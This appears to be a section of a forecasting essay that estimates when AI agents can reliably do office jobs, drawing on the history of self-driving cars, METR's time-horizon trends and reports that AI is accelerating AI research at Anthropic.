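### Self-driving cars

Andrej Karpathy, who led AI at Tesla for about five years, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first "nine" of reliability. In his experience with cars, each further nine takes about as much work as the last. METR's curve implies something similar. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds of success by ten, which takes about four doublings of the horizon, or 15 months at the recent pace. Karpathy thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. Each nine could take less time for agents, even if the work is equal, because AI companies are quickly adding staff and computing power.

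Self-driving cars took more than two decades to get from demonstration to paid service. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle steered itself for 98% of a drive across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and in October 2015 it sent a blind man alone through Austin, Texas, in a car with no steering wheel. The project became Waymo, which launched a paid service around Phoenix in December 2018 with safety drivers in its cars. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, five years after the first solo trip.

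Waymo's stages resemble the ones that businesses use for agents. The safety driver did the job of a human reviewer, and the limited service area restricted the car much as narrow permissions restrict an agent. A single failure can set deployment back, as happened at Cruise, a competitor. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

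The comparison with self-driving cars probably overstates the wait for most office agents. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven. If an average trip is eight miles, a car matching that record would complete 99.99999% of trips without a death. That is seven nines of reliability, five more than the bookkeeping office needs. At 15 months per nine, those five would take more than six years. An office agent can also stop and ask for help, which is difficult for a car at 60 miles an hour, and a manager can often reverse the agent's mistakes. A developer can release a better model to every customer on the same day, whereas Waymo had to equip cars and prepare for each new city.

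Agents have a harder job than self-driving cars in two respects. First, driving is one task repeated billions of times, so developers can apply what they learn from each mile to the next, while two companies' monthly accounts may have little in common. Second, few people try to trick a self-driving car, and they gain little if they succeed, but an agent that pays invoices attracts thieves. Forecasts for that kind of work may therefore be too optimistic if they are based on the history of self-driving cars.

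### Why the doubling time may change

Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The recent figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. METR has seen no sign of the growth slowing, but it notes that a curve that later levels off looks exponential early on, so small differences in the data would imply very different ceilings. Forecasters may therefore see little warning of a slowdown in the chart, and they have to consider what is driving the growth.

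The rapid growth of reinforcement learning, one cause of agents' fast progress, may be running out of room. Developers could scale it up with little extra computing power while it used a small share of their total. If it takes 1% of the computing for a new model, a company can do ten times as much and raise the total by only 9%. Another tenfold increase nearly doubles the total. A third multiplies it by 5.5, and from then on reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the company's whole supply of chips. Suppose this slows the doubling time for the length of job agents can do from 3.6 months to seven in September 2027. The date when they can do an eight-hour job then moves from June 2028 to February 2029.

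Kwa's note assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly. That slowdown would push a forecast of 2030 later but would not affect a forecast of 2028. Developers may also find something new to scale up, as they did with reinforcement learning, and Kwa thinks one or two more such discoveries could keep progress going.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the findings of METR staff who spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused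 perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Because of the report, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that happening by November 2026 below 4%. All of them now expect that in 2027 an AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will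 arrive before 2028. Such an AI would presumably also be good at spotting fake invoices, so this forecast implies that nearly every limit on unattended agents would disappear at about the same time.

One report is weak support for that, especially since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Estimates from the benchmark scores range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, but some extrapolate from Anthropic's own surveys and charts. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its research.

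The 1.7 figure is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's assumptions. In Kwa's note, research output depends on labor and computing power, and multiplying labor by k multiplies output by at most k^0.35. For labor alone to raise output 1.7-fold, AI would have to make the workforce at least 4.6 times as productive. The note's formula for the speed-up is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of work automated, so AI would have to automate at least 78% of the work. Kwa's estimate for January 2026 was 25% to 50%. Either automation has advanced very quickly since then, or AI also helps researchers get more out of their chips, or the 1.7 figure is too high. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

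Agents help OpenAI's researchers write more code and run more experiments, but the company doesn't expect overall progress to increase as much because research has many other potential bottlenecks. It still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

METR's time horizons don't show a jump like the one at Anthropic. In January the doubling time for models released since 2024 was 89 days (about 2.9 months), slightly shorter than the recent 3.6 months, though METR has since changed its tasks. If a further 1.7-fold speed-up did show up in the time horizons, they would double about every two months and the eight-hour job would be ready around September 2027. But METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. If horizons on messy work started 33 times shorter and kept doubling every seven months, a messy version of the same job would still not be ready until 2033.
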